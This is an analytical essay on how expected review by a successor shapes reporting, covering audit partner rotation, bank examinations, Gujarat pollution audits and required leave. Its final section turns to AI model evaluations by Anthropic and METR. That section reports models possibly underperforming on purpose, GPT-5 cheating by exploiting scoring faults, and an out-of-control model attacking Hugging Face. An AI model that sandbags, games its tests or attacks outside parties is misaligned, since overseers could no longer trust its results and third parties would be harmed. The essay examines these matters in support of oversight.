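An incoming partner who shadows the outgoing one for months could notice a client's unpaid debt before the handover, which gives the outgoing partner a strong reason to deal with it at once. But the newcomer also takes part in the final year's decisions. A loan officer in Argentina who took over a failing firm's loan could put all the blame on the predecessor, whereas a partner who sat in on the last audit may have to explain why nobody mentioned the debt at the time.

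Firms sometimes bring in a new review partner, who checks the lead partner's conclusions, during the lead partner's last year. Gipper and colleagues found that a new review partner was about 7 percentage points more likely to arrive in the lead partner's fifth and last year than in the third, compared with a typical rate of three audits in ten. So some departing partners face a new reviewer's questions while they can still correct the accounts.

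### Whether a colleague will tell

An incoming partner who finds an old mistake can correct it quietly through an adjustment or push the company to restate its accounts. A restatement may bring lawsuits against the partner's own firm and drive the client away. At the Argentine bank, an officer who downgraded a colleague's borrower caused no such trouble, since the bank wanted to know and the rating stayed inside the bank. Incoming audit partners have more reason than those officers to protect a predecessor, because doing so also protects the firm.

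Audit partners do not always report bad news before handing over a client. Gipper and colleagues found that companies were more likely to announce a restatement in a new partner's first two years. In an average year 6% of companies announced one, and the chance was about 1.4 percentage points higher in a partner's first year than in the third. This is some evidence that incoming partners bring out errors, but it fits poorly with anticipated discovery. If departing partners had dealt with their mistakes for fear of the successor, restatements should have been most common in their last year.

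Much of the increase seems to come from audits where the new lead partner arrived with a new review partner or senior manager. Senior managers run much of the daily work, and one who stays on has a stake in the old decisions. A new partner who depends on that manager to explain past decisions may be slower to learn of a mistake, or less willing to embarrass the person who made it. But a team with more new members may also notice more mistakes, and the records do not show whether such teams find more or are more willing to report what they find.

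In China, two partners sign every audit report, so researchers can see when a successor has worked with their predecessor. *The Effect of Previous Working Relationship between Rotating Partners* (Zhang, Xu and Li, 2017) covers 454 compulsory handovers between 2003 and 2009. In 318 of them (70%), the incoming partner had previously signed a report with the outgoing one.

| Relationship between the two partners | Handovers | Outgoing partner came back after two years |
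|---|---|---|
| Had signed a report together | 318 | 52.8% |
| Had not signed a report together | 136 | 30.9% |

The gap remained after Zhang and colleagues controlled for the partner's age and experience, the audit firm's size and the client's condition. In their fullest model, the odds of returning were about 2.7 times as high when the two partners had worked together. Audit quality, judged by indirect signs that managers had manipulated profits, improved after handovers between partners who had not worked together. It improved much less, and on some measures not at all, when the partners had worked together.

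Audit partners told Zhang and colleagues in interviews that the outgoing partner often picks the successor, usually in private because regulators might punish it. Chinese audit firms commonly give most of the profit from a client to the partners who won it and run its audit, so an outgoing partner has a lot to lose if the successor upsets or keeps the client. The ideal successor is a friend who looks after the client for two years and then hands it back. Such a friend is unlikely to look for old mistakes.

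Sometimes the handover is only nominal. The Shanghai Aijian Corporation was involved in a fraud of 1.7 billion yuan between 1998 and 2002, while its audit firm, Lixin, approved its accounts every year. Investigators later found that two accountants had signed reports prepared by the previous auditors without taking part in the audits.

Zhang and colleagues measured what happened after the handover and combined the five years before it into one period, so their results do not directly show how departing partners behave in their final year. But their figures make fear of the successor a less likely explanation for the final-year adjustments that Lennox and colleagues found. If most Chinese successors were former co-signers, and many outgoing partners expected to come back, few had much to fear from a successor reading the file. Inspection by the ministry, or a weaker wish to please the client,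 then looks more plausible. A useful test would be whether departing partners make more adjustments before handing over to a stranger than to a friend.

### A rival firm as the successor

An outgoing partner should have more to fear from a rival audit firm than from a successor at the same firm, because the rival firm has no colleague to protect and can gain by showing that the old firm did poor work. But the rival firm has only just won the client, and the managers who hired it may have approved the figures it would have to challenge. The old firm also loses the client's fees whatever it does in the final year, so it may prefer to put its effort elsewhere.

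South Korea has required companies to change audit firms after six years, and it publishes audit hours. Winn cites a 2013 study by Bae, Kallapur and Rho, who found that hours fell in the three years before a compulsory change. This looks like the loss of interest Winn found in the experiment, but across the whole audit team. But Korean companies also could not dismiss a new audit firm for three years, and Winn points out that auditors who cannot lose a client have less reason to work hard for it. That rule may explain some of the fall.

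Italian rules limit an audit firm to nine years with a client and an individual partner to seven. If the first partner stays for the full seven years, the next has only two before another firm takes over. *Short Horizon for Audit Partner and Audit Quality* (2026) compares partners with longer and shorter terms under these rules. It predicts that partners with less time ahead will put less effort into learning about the client, because they have fewer years to use what they learn. Companies whose partners had the shorter term did have lower audit quality.

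This is evidence against the idea that partners do better work because they fear a rival's arrival. But a partner with a two-year term is new to the client for much of it, so the low quality may come from inexperience as well as the approaching end of the term. At a firm without the nine-year limit, a partner near the end of a long term would know the client's business.

Italian audit firms also have to win reappointment every three years. Sissons and Trombetta (2014), in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality*, point out that this gives a firm a reason to please the client at the end of its first and second terms. That reason disappears in the third term, the last that the law allows, so a firm might become stricter then even if it gave no thought to the rival that will read its work. Better audits in the third term would therefore not be enough to show that fear of exposure was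 the cause.

The US records include the final year before a company changed audit firms, although these changes were not scheduled. Gipper and colleagues found that the outgoing firm's team spent about 8% more hours on the client in that year. The accounts for that year were still about 4 percentage points more likely than usual to need restating later (the average rate was 17%). When they did need restating, the outgoing firm was 18 percentage points more likely to have warned of serious weaknesses in the company's financial controls.

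The outgoing firms worked longer, missed more errors and gave more warnings. The likely explanation is that troubled companies change auditors more often, sometimes because the auditor has just criticised them. Auditors who do not know they are in their last year also cannot be reacting to a successor, so unscheduled changes provide little evidence on whether expecting a rival firm to take over makes an auditor more careful. Scheduled changes in Korea and Italy give no sign that a rival firm has more effect than a colleague from the same firm, though neither country provides a clean comparison.

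### Outside inspectors

Winn suggests that PCAOB inspections may already supply the outside check that supporters of changing audit firms want, without losing what the old firm knows about the client. Inspectors don't work for any audit firm and can begin disciplinary proceedings. Former employees of one of the four largest firms told Winn that the firm fined partners $50,000 for each serious deficiency that inspectors found in their audits. The auditors in the experiment also rated a good result in a PCAOB inspection as clearly more important to partners than a good result in other reviews.

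An inspector can come in any year, so a partner has a reason to be careful in the second year as well as the fifth. A successor due in three years gives a partner much less reason to act now. In Winn's experiment, auditors who were staying with the large client planned 70 more hours when an inspection was likely. Winn also cites a 2013 study from outside the laboratory, in which Lamoreaux found that auditors in countries open to PCAOB inspection were more likely than those in countries that kept the inspectors out to warn that a company might fail or that its controls were weak.

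Inspectors see few audits. Inspection results exist for about 9% of the audits that Gipper and colleagues studied, and about a third of those had a deficiency, so inspectors faulted roughly 3% of all audits in a year. They choose the audits they consider risky, so a partner with a troublesome client is more likely to be inspected than other partners. An incoming partner, by contrast, takes over every file. Choosing audits at random would spread the risk of inspection more evenly.

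Partners' careers seem to depend more on what outside inspectors find than on what colleagues find. Gipper and colleagues studied partners who left a client before five years were up without a reason such as retirement or promotion. In the year before such a departure, a severe PCAOB finding was about 16 percentage points more likely than usual, but problems found by the firm's own inspectors were no more common. Audit firms may be quicker to move a partner whom an outsider has criticised. Internal findings also include minor faults, such as missing paperwork, that would not justify removing anyone.

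## Examiners, inspectors and second checks

Audit inspectors see few files, but two sets of outside examiners regularly visit most US banks. A state-chartered bank answers to its state's banking department and to a federal agency. That agency is the Federal Reserve if the bank has joined the Federal Reserve System, and otherwise the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. Congress passed the Riegle Act in 1994 partly to spare these banks two examinations in the same year. State and federal examiners now take turns, with an examination every 12 months, or every 18 for smaller banks, so each is the other's successor.

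### State and federal examiners in turn

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) uses alternating examinations to compare how strictly two agencies judge the same bank. The study appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2014, but the figures here come from the April 2013 version. Banks normally choose their supervisor when they choose a charter, and a shaky bank may choose a lenient one, so a simple comparison of agencies would mix the examiner's strictness with the bank's health. Alternation avoids this problem because the agencies take turns on a schedule that doesn't depend on the bank's condition.

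Examiners judge a bank's capital, loan quality, management, earnings, access to cash and exposure to market movements, then give it an overall rating from 1 (best) to 5. The rating affects what the bank pays for deposit insurance and whether it may merge or open branches. Only banks rated 1 or 2 take part in the alternation. The study covers examinations from 1996 to 2010, and the table shows how often a federal examiner was responsible when a rating changed.

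| Banks | Federal share of downgrades | Federal share of upgrades |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating between the state and the Federal Reserve | 73% | 35% |
| Alternating between the state and the FDIC | 60% | 46% |
| All | 62% | 45% |
| All, counting only downgrades to 3, 4 or 5 | 69% | – |

Agarwal and colleagues describe federal examiners as about twice as likely as state examiners to downgrade a bank. That slightly overstates the ratio for the whole sample, which is about 1.6 (62 to 38), and understates it for the Federal Reserve's banks, where it is 2.7. The gap was widest in the rating for management, where examiners have the most discretion.

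State examiners then reversed much of what the federal examiners had done. Federal examinations produced about seven more downgrades than upgrades per 100 banks, and the state examinations that followed produced about five more upgrades than downgrades. The average rating follows a sawtooth pattern over time.

The federal downgrades reflect a difference between the agencies rather than a successor finding what a predecessor left out. If a newcomer's fresh look were responsible, ratings should also have worsened when the state examiner took over from the federal one, but they improved.

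Some evidence suggests that the lenient agency was wrong. Banks that federal examiners had rated worse than state examiners had were more likely to later receive a rating of 4 or 5. A gap one standard deviation larger raised that likelihood by 40%. The gap was also larger in states where more banks failed, although Agarwal and colleagues warn that they can't show leniency caused the failures.

State examiners were most lenient when the local economy was weak. A one-standard-deviation rise in a state's unemployment rate widened the gap by about half. States that spent more on training had smaller gaps. The researchers found no sign that examiners went easy on banks in the hope of being hired by them.

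The Conference of State Bank Supervisors, which represents the state agencies, defended its members by arguing that an examination is one step in a longer process (CSBS 2018). An examiner may criticise a lending policy this year, but the losses may not appear until the next examination or later. On this view, a federal downgrade need not mean that the state examiner missed anything. But the same delay applies to weaknesses that federal examiners notice first, and those should lead to downgrades when the state next examines the bank, so the delay can't explain why most downgrades come from one side.

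### Whether anyone owns up before the federal turn

If expecting a federal examiner to discover problems disciplined state examiners, they would downgrade a bank themselves instead of leaving it to their federal colleague. The study can't test this directly. Ratings rarely change between examinations, so there are no monthly state ratings to track as the federal examination approaches, as there were for the loan officers in Argentina. Every state examiner in the sample also expected a federal successor, so there was no comparison group of examiners who expected none.

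Agarwal and colleagues found that state examiners were less strict than federal ones, even though a federal examiner would follow them. They also studied banks that switched to alternating supervision after state and federal examiners had both overseen them in every period. They followed these banks for two years before and after the change, and compared them with similar national banks and savings institutions whose supervision stayed the same. The banks that began to alternate received better ratings and reported fewer bad loans.

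The researchers assume that when both agencies examined a bank together, the stricter agency's view prevailed. If so, the prospect of a federal examiner the following year disciplined the state examiner less than working alongside one did.

One possible reason is that a state examiner has little to lose from exposure. The examiner works for the state, and a state official who wants to protect local jobs may not think less of someone whom a federal agency overrules. A healthy bank can also get into trouble within a year, so a federal downgrade in spring proves little about what anyone could have seen the previous spring. These explanations are guesses. Agarwal and colleagues used state examiners' CVs to measure how many later found jobs in the financial sector, but they did not test whether a federal downgrade harmed the career of the state examiner who had rated the bank before.

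Expecting a successor can also make reports too harsh. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a federal examiner who expects a lenient state colleague to follow might mark a bank down before its condition justifies it.

Bank managers changed some of their reports before federal examiners arrived. Banks file figures on their loans, capital and profits every quarter, and examiners check them when they visit. Banks reported more overdue loans, more capital and lower profits after a federal examination than after a state one. Agarwal and colleagues found that bad loans, expenses and profits began to shift in the two quarters before a federal examination, though capital hardly moved.

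Admitting to more bad loans before an examination has been called window-dressing, although the term usually means making accounts look better. Suppose the furniture maker's lender is a small US bank that still lists the loan as sound. If the bank's manager expects a strict examiner to reclassify the loan in the spring, it makes sense to reclassify it in the winter accounts, when the change still looks like the judgment of someone who knows the bank's borrowers.

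This is the closest thing to anticipated discovery in the study. Borrowers have no reason to fall behind on a schedule that suits the examiners, so the timing is probably due to the managers. But the evidence is thin. The 2013 version describes these results without giving the estimates, and the researchers consider the behaviour limited. Managers may also have found problems they had not known about while reviewing their loan files for the visit, in which case they were making more effort rather than being more candid.

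### What a new inspector finds

A federal examiner differs from a state examiner in strictness and also comes to the bank after an absence. Jin and Lee (2018), in *A Tale of Repetition*, used records of Florida restaurant inspections to separate strictness from the effect of repeat visits. Inspectors pay more attention on their first visit to a restaurant than on later ones. After allowing for differences in strictness, Jin and Lee found that a new inspector reported 13% to 18% more violations than the previous inspector had on their second visit.

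This is good evidence that a fresh look helps, and it suggests that attention slips as early as the second visit. Limiting assignments to three or five years would not prevent most of that loss.

The comparison does not test whether inspectors look harder on a last visit because someone else will come next, and they probably have little reason to. An inspector who overlooks a dirty refrigerator in March is safe when a successor finds it dirty in September, because it could have become dirty in between. The loan officer is at more risk because the furniture maker's cancelled contract is dated. A successor may therefore find much more than a predecessor did without being able to show that the predecessor knew about it.

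### The rotation rules for bank examiners

The agencies also rotate their own people. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises banks with national charters. In *Bank Supervision* (2024), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared the OCC's rules with those of the Federal Reserve and the FDIC.

| Role | Limit |
|---|---|
| Federal Reserve and OCC staff in roles like that of an FDIC case manager | Five years |
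| FDIC examiners in charge | Five years |
| FDIC examiners in charge of small banks | Two examinations in a row |
| FDIC case managers for large banks | None |

The limit for small banks comes from American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*. At a bank that the FDIC examined every 18 months, the limit would bring in a new examiner in charge three years after the first examination, the same interval as at the Argentine bank.

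These rules are officially meant to prevent regulatory capture, which GAO defines as a regulator acting in the interest of the industry instead of the public. The FDIC has listed 11 ways of reducing that risk, and GAO names the rotation of examiners in charge as one of them. GAO is concerned that examiners who stay with one bank for years grow close to its managers. It does not argue that examiners would report more because a successor will read their files.

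A case manager at the FDIC reviews examination reports and is the main contact for a large bank. Examiners of two banks told GAO about biased conduct by case managers, including informal meetings with the bank that may have been improper. In 2024, GAO recommended that the FDIC consider rotating case managers. The FDIC objected that case managers work from regional offices and are a safeguard against examiners who get too close to a bank. It also complained that some findings seemed to rest only on interviews with individual examiners. GAO accepted that rotating every case manager could be onerous, and limited its recommendation to large and complex banks. The FDIC had not acted on it by June 2026, according to GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026).

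GAO was reviewing the agencies because Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank had failed in March 2023, at an estimated cost of $3.2 billion to the deposit insurance fund. Examiners had recorded numerous concerns about both banks as early as 2018, but the agencies took no enforcement action to make the banks fix them. Fear of a successor might persuade an examiner to write a concern down, but these concerns were already in writing and the agencies did too little about them.

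In other cases the file may not contain the concern at all. GAO asked about four banks, and FDIC examiners of two of them said that managers had changed or deleted substantial findings without consulting the examiners. One examiner in charge found out only on seeing the final report. If the agency keeps only the final version, the next examiner can't tell a deleted finding from a problem that nobody noticed.

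Keeping drafts would help, but the OCC has argued against it. In American Banker's *OCC needs better processes for avoiding regulatory capture*, the agency says that early drafts may rest on incomplete information and make it harder to retrieve what matters. This is a fair point about record-keeping, but without the drafts, an examiner who softens a conclusion before the final version has less reason to fear that a successor will find out.

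If a Federal Reserve examiner takes a job at a bank that they examined in the previous 12 months, the regional Reserve Bank must review their working papers. The reviewers consider whether the prospect of the job compromised the findings, according to *The Board Should Finalize Guidance to Clearly Define Those Considered Senior Examiners* (2020), a report by the Federal Reserve's inspector general. An examiner who is discussing a job with a bank they recently examined can therefore expect somebody to reread their work if they take it. The FDIC also reviews departing examiners' papers in some cases, but GAO found that the agency had no process for learning where departing staff were going, which made it hard to know whose papers to review.

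No study seems to have tested whether bank examiners report more bad news as their own rotation approaches. The agencies presumably have the records needed to test this, since they know who led each examination, when that person had to rotate and what ratings they gave. The most useful cases would be examiners who expected to leave and then stayed.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In a back-check, someone else repeats a sample of a reviewer's work, but the reviewer keeps the client. This creates some of the threat of discovery that a successor would.

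The best-known test comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where each industrial plant had been choosing and paying the private auditor who measured its pollution. This gave the auditor a reason to please the plant. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment to see whether different arrangements would make the auditors more honest. Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, but the researchers found that 59% did. At least 52% of plants were therefore wrongly reported as compliant. The false readings tended to be just below the limit.

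The experiment covered 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat, according to 3ie, the organisation that supported it. The researchers left some plants under the old system and put 233 under a new one with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- The auditor received a flat fee from a central pool, set high enough to cover the cost of measuring and leave a modest profit.
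- An independent agency went back to a random sample of plants, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
- In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accurate reports.

Duflo and colleagues found that auditors under the new system reported more truthfully and falsely passed a much smaller share of plants. The plants cut their pollution as a result.

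None of this improvement can be credited to back-checks alone, because every plant that got them under the new system also got random assignment and central pay. Auditors might have become honest because the plants could no longer dismiss them, even if nobody had repeated any measurements. The bonus came a year later, so comparing the two years might show something about its effect, but by then the auditors also had a year's experience of the new system.

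The changes probably also depended on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor with a flat fee could save money by staying at home and inventing the readings. Under the old system, back-checks might have failed because a plant that wanted a clean report could keep hiring an auditor whom the agency had caught, and might even prefer one. To measure the effect of back-checks alone, the researchers would have needed another group of plants that still chose and paid their auditors but faced the repeat visits. That effect might have been small even if back-checks mattered in the full package.

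The back-check agency came within weeks, so an auditor could not easily claim that conditions had changed. It was also independent of the auditor, so it had no colleague to protect. A successor at a bank often lacks these advantages.

### Two weeks away from the desk

Banks can put someone else in charge of a person's work by requiring that person to take time away. In its *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (1996), the Federal Reserve tells banks to keep employees in sensitive posts, such as trading and wire transfers, away from their duties for at least two consecutive weeks. It issued the guidance after illegal activities had caused large trading losses, and kept the two-week rule when it revised the guidance in October 2025.

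The reasoning is that most frauds need constant attention from the person committing them. Suppose a trader has lost $5 million on a forbidden bet and hides the loss behind an invented trade that seems to cancel it out. The invented trade has a settlement date, on which another bank is supposed to pay. Before that date the trader has to delete the trade and enter a new one. If the trader is away, no money comes, and even a stand-in who is neither suspicious nor especially able will telephone the other bank and learn that it has no record of the trade.

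Under the guidance, an employee's required absence must last long enough for all pending transactions to clear. The bank must cut off the employee's remote access, and colleagues must not carry out the absent person's instructions. The Federal Reserve puts most weight on having another employee process the work each day, because the absence alone would reveal much less. Smaller banks may rotate duties continuously instead. If a bank makes an exception for someone, it should record the reason and tell its internal auditors.

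The guidance recommends mandatory leave as sound practice but gives no figures on how many frauds it uncovers or prevents. The leave is meant to expose fraud while the trader is away, but it could also deter it, because a trader who knows that two weeks away are unavoidable may never start. A trader already hiding a forbidden bet, given notice of the dates, could close it quietly, which ends the fraud without any admission, or hide it with an invented trade that settles a month later. The trader could also report it before leaving, but no study seems to have measured any of these responses.

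Required leave would do little to expose the problem with the furniture maker's loan. The loan officer is hiding the fact that its rating should be lower, and nothing happens if nobody touches the rating for two weeks. The stand-in would see a firm with good ratings and on-time payments. Unless the owner happened to call, nothing would have changed by the time the officer returned.

### How the substitutes compare

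The table compares full rotation with random rotation, back-checks and required leave. Under random rotation, everyone reaches the handover date, but the bank moves only some of them, and nobody knows in advance which ones.

| Arrangement | Chance of detecting one hidden problem | Main cost | Knowledge lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rotation | The successor's chance of finding and reporting it, since every file changes hands | Training and handover, and careless work by people about to leave | The most, and for good |
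| Random rotation | The same chance, multiplied by the chance of a handover | Lower, because fewer people move | Only where a handover happens |
| Back-checks | The checker's chance of finding it, multiplied by the share of files checked | A second person's time on each file in the sample | None |
| Required leave | High if the secret needs daily attention, close to zero otherwise | Cover for two weeks | Little, and the employee brings it back |

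The Argentine loan officers were better off owning up if the chance of detection was above a threshold, and estimates of that threshold range from about 22% to 44%. If a successor finds and reports half of all hidden problems but the handover is only 50% likely, the chance of detection is 25%, which is above the lowest estimate but below the highest.

A bank could also randomise the handover date. If it moves each officer with a probability of one in 36 every month, the average term is three years. An officer who hopes that the furniture maker will recover within three months faces only an 8% chance of a handover in that time. Over a year the chance of a handover is 29%, and if successors find half of all problems, the chance of detection is about 14%. The pressure to report is always fairly weak, but it never disappears the way it does in the middle of a fixed term.

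Back-checks look much weaker when there is only one secret to find. If a bank checks one file in ten and the checker finds half of the hidden problems, the chance of detecting the furniture maker's problem is 5%. Exposure would then have to be 20 times as bad for the officer as an admission, and in Argentina it was between two and five times as bad. Without a heavier penalty, the bank would have to check between 44% and 88% of its files to bring that multiple down to the Argentine range, and a handover might then be cheaper.

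A reviewer who routinely hides problems is more likely to be caught than one who does it once. If an auditor in Gujarat had 20 plants and behaved like the average under the old system, about ten of the reports would be false. With repeat measurements at one plant in ten, there would be a 65% chance of checking at least one of those ten plants. (The one-in-ten rate is an illustration, not the experiment's own rate.) An auditor might explain away one bad reading, but a series of readings just under the limit is harder to excuse. Back-checks therefore suit repetitive work with many similar reports, and they can be done in any month.

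A back-checker can't repeat a loan officer's judgement of an Indian farmer the way they can remeasure a chimney. But for crop loans, a back-check at least avoids the damage a handover does, because the officer who knows the farmer stays responsible until the loan comes due.

Leave and back-checks could make up for each other's weaknesses. While the loan officer is away, the bank could have the stand-in visit two or three randomly chosen clients and rate them without seeing the officer's rating. This would give silent omissions some chance of being found, and the bank is already paying the stand-in to cover the work. The stand-in would be less independent than the agency in Gujarat, however, because the officer returns after two weeks and will probably cover the stand-in's clients later in the year.

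## How AI models are evaluated and what a later reviewer can re-examine

Employees of the company that builds an AI model do most of the testing for dangerous abilities. They set the model tasks, such as breaking into a practice computer network or carrying out AI research, keep a transcript of each attempt, and report to the managers who decide on release. The company usually publishes a system card, a document about the model's abilities and risks, with the model. The testers are in much the same position as the loan officer, because a bad result can delay a product that colleagues have worked on for months and can suggest that the testers were wrong to pass a similar model earlier.

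### Who tests the models and who hears the result

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also publishes Risk Reports that cover several models at once, including some it has not released. The first came out in February 2026 and the second on 14 August. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was a trial run for them, and Anthropic released it with two reviews, one by another of its teams and one by outsiders.

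One outside evaluator is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models and checks what developers write about their own models. *Progress Report* (2025) describes METR's tests of OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release. Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a month-long pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally.

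Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, have also tested some models before release under voluntary agreements. They report much of what they find to the developers and their own governments, and the public sees only part of it.

In autumn 2026, Anthropic began letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team had six people, with company equipment and desks. According to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, where regulators station resident examiners inside large banks. METR does not have a bank regulator's legal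 power to be there.

METR accepts free use of Anthropic's models but takes no payment from the company for this work. Anthropic does pay the consulting firm Accenture, which will also place evaluators inside the company. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic also said pooled or government funding would be better. Pollution auditors in Gujarat had the same conflict of interest while the plants they audited were paying them.

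METR's access has varied from review to review. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) both list what Anthropic handed over. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had much less material for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR had the widest access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

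| What METR examined | Published | What METR could see | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | October 2025 | Unredacted drafts, an internal review, answers to its questions | Checked it for confidential material; changed nothing |
| Automated research, February 2026 Risk Report | May 2026 | Survey questions, some monitoring results, summaries of follow-up conversations | Could veto or redact; did neither |
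| Misalignment, August 2026 Risk Report | October 2026 | The internal version of the report | Could veto or redact; did neither |
| Automated research, August 2026 Risk Report and the months after it | November 2026 | The private report, internal data, about fifteen staff interviews | Could redact non-public facts; removed most of the key evidence |

### Where bad news can get softer

The people who run an evaluation reduce many attempts, scores and opinions to a few sentences, and they make choices along the way, starting with which test to use. By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's tests of independent work that the tests could no longer measure its limits. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff for the February Risk Report. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months,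 given modest improvements to the software around it.

The lowest answer respondents could choose was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. Fifteen people who each put the chance at 45% would have given the same answers as fifteen who put it at 1%. Yet the report used the result to support its conclusion that the risk of a catastrophe was very low. The survey's wording also leaned towards reassurance, as one table covered abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months.

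Five of the 16 at first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic staff then asked those five to clarify what they had meant, and four ended up below 50%. METR found no reason to think anyone had applied strong pressure, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. If nobody asks the other eleven whether they were too relaxed, even a gentle follow-up can only lower the total.

METR also objected to the question of whether an AI system could fully replace researchers. A system that ran every experiment while humans chose the direction could speed up AI research enormously, so it could be dangerous even if it couldn't replace them.

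Testers also decide how hard to try to draw out what a model can do. They may give it better tools, more time or many attempts. In 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work. METR thought the model might manage hour-long software tasks reliably with a very expensive set-up, such as running it 1,000 times and taking the most common answer. METR considered this a minor point, because such a set-up would be impractical and the model would still be far from dangerous. But a tester who stops early gets a reassuring result, and the file doesn't record the ability that more effort would have revealed. A successor could find it only by running the tests again with more effort.

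A model might also deliberately underperform in an evaluation. Before relying on the 2025 results, METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce the relevant abilities, and that nobody had seen it underperform on purpose. OpenAI answered a similar list for GPT-5.

Some transcripts are hard to score. When METR tested GPT-5, it used another AI system to read the model's reasoning and found many cases of cheating. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a task, solves it honestly in 50 and passes another 10 by exploiting a fault in the scoring program. A tester who accepts every pass reports a success rate of 60%. Counting the cheats as failures gives 50%, and throwing them out gives 50 out of 90, or 56%. None of these figures is dishonest, but a tester with a stake can pick the one that best supports the desired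 conclusion. A low rate helps show that a model is too weak to be dangerous, while a rate that leaves out the cheating helps show that it behaves well.

Someone then writes a conclusion using ratings such as "low" and "very low", which have no fixed numerical meaning. Two careful readers of the same evidence can therefore choose different ratings, and neither can prove the other wrong. This makes the conclusion "soft" information in the Argentine study's terms.

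### What stays in the file

Each transcript records what the model wrote, the commands it ran and their results, so a later reader can follow the whole episode. In August 2026, METR (2026) reported that a first scan of its own evaluations had so far found no evidence that AI agents had hacked outside parties. Because the transcripts had been kept, METR could check old tests for a problem it had not looked for before. According to IT之家, METR also read thousands of logs on company-supplied laptops when it investigated an attack by an out-of-control OpenAI model on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

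A transcript shows only what the tester tried. It may also be incomplete, since developers often show users a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the original. METR asks developers to confirm that it has the original. Anyone who wants to run a different test needs the same version of the model and the same tools. Outsiders can retest a public model for as long as the developer offers it. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, of every model it has publicly released for as long as the company exists. Outsiders can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that for the November 2026 assessment, METR worked from records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models.

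METR documents its earlier drafts better than the bank regulator whose managers deleted findings. The first draft of its 2025 pilot review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues with Anthropic's report. The published version listed 3 and 9, mostly because Anthropic had revised the report in between. The published review includes both sets of numbers but not the earlier list of issues. For the February 2026 Risk Report, METR published two complete reviews, one of the report as it stood and one of the report as Anthropic had promised to correct it, so anyone can see what the correction was.

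Few people are allowed to read the rest. METR signed a non-disclosure agreement with Anthropic, and at first only a small group within METR could see the 2025 draft. The group needed permission to discuss the model with Apollo Research, another evaluator that had tested an early version. Anthropic's answers to the list of assumptions remain unpublished. Unlike an incoming loan officer, who routinely gets the whole file, the next reviewer of METR's work would therefore have to negotiate access from the beginning, and Anthropic would decide whether to grant it.

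Two sets of rules now require companies to keep some of this material. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, signatories agree to send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model around the time of release, and to keep a record of their tests and results for ten years after the model goes on the market. They also agree to bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is as safe as one that has already passed, or they searched early and found nobody suitable.

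California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risk. With each new frontier model, they must also summarise their risk assessment and state how far outside evaluators took part. A developer that redacts one of these documents must describe what it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and must keep the unredacted text for five years. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It does not require developers to admit outside evaluators, because legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits before passing the bill.

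Neither set of rules entitles the next outside evaluator to read the records. The AI Office can ask for the European ones.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The most consequential disagreement so far between a developer and a later reviewer concerns the speed of Anthropic's own research. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". The factor matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires the company to do more about safety if progress accelerates dramatically. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, this threshold is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause.

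The private version of the report expressed less certainty. It put the central estimate just below two and judged that figure more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

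The public sentence was probably true as written, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it left out how close the estimate was to 2 and how unsure the company felt. A reader of the published report could not have detected this softening. METR found it by comparing two versions of the same document.

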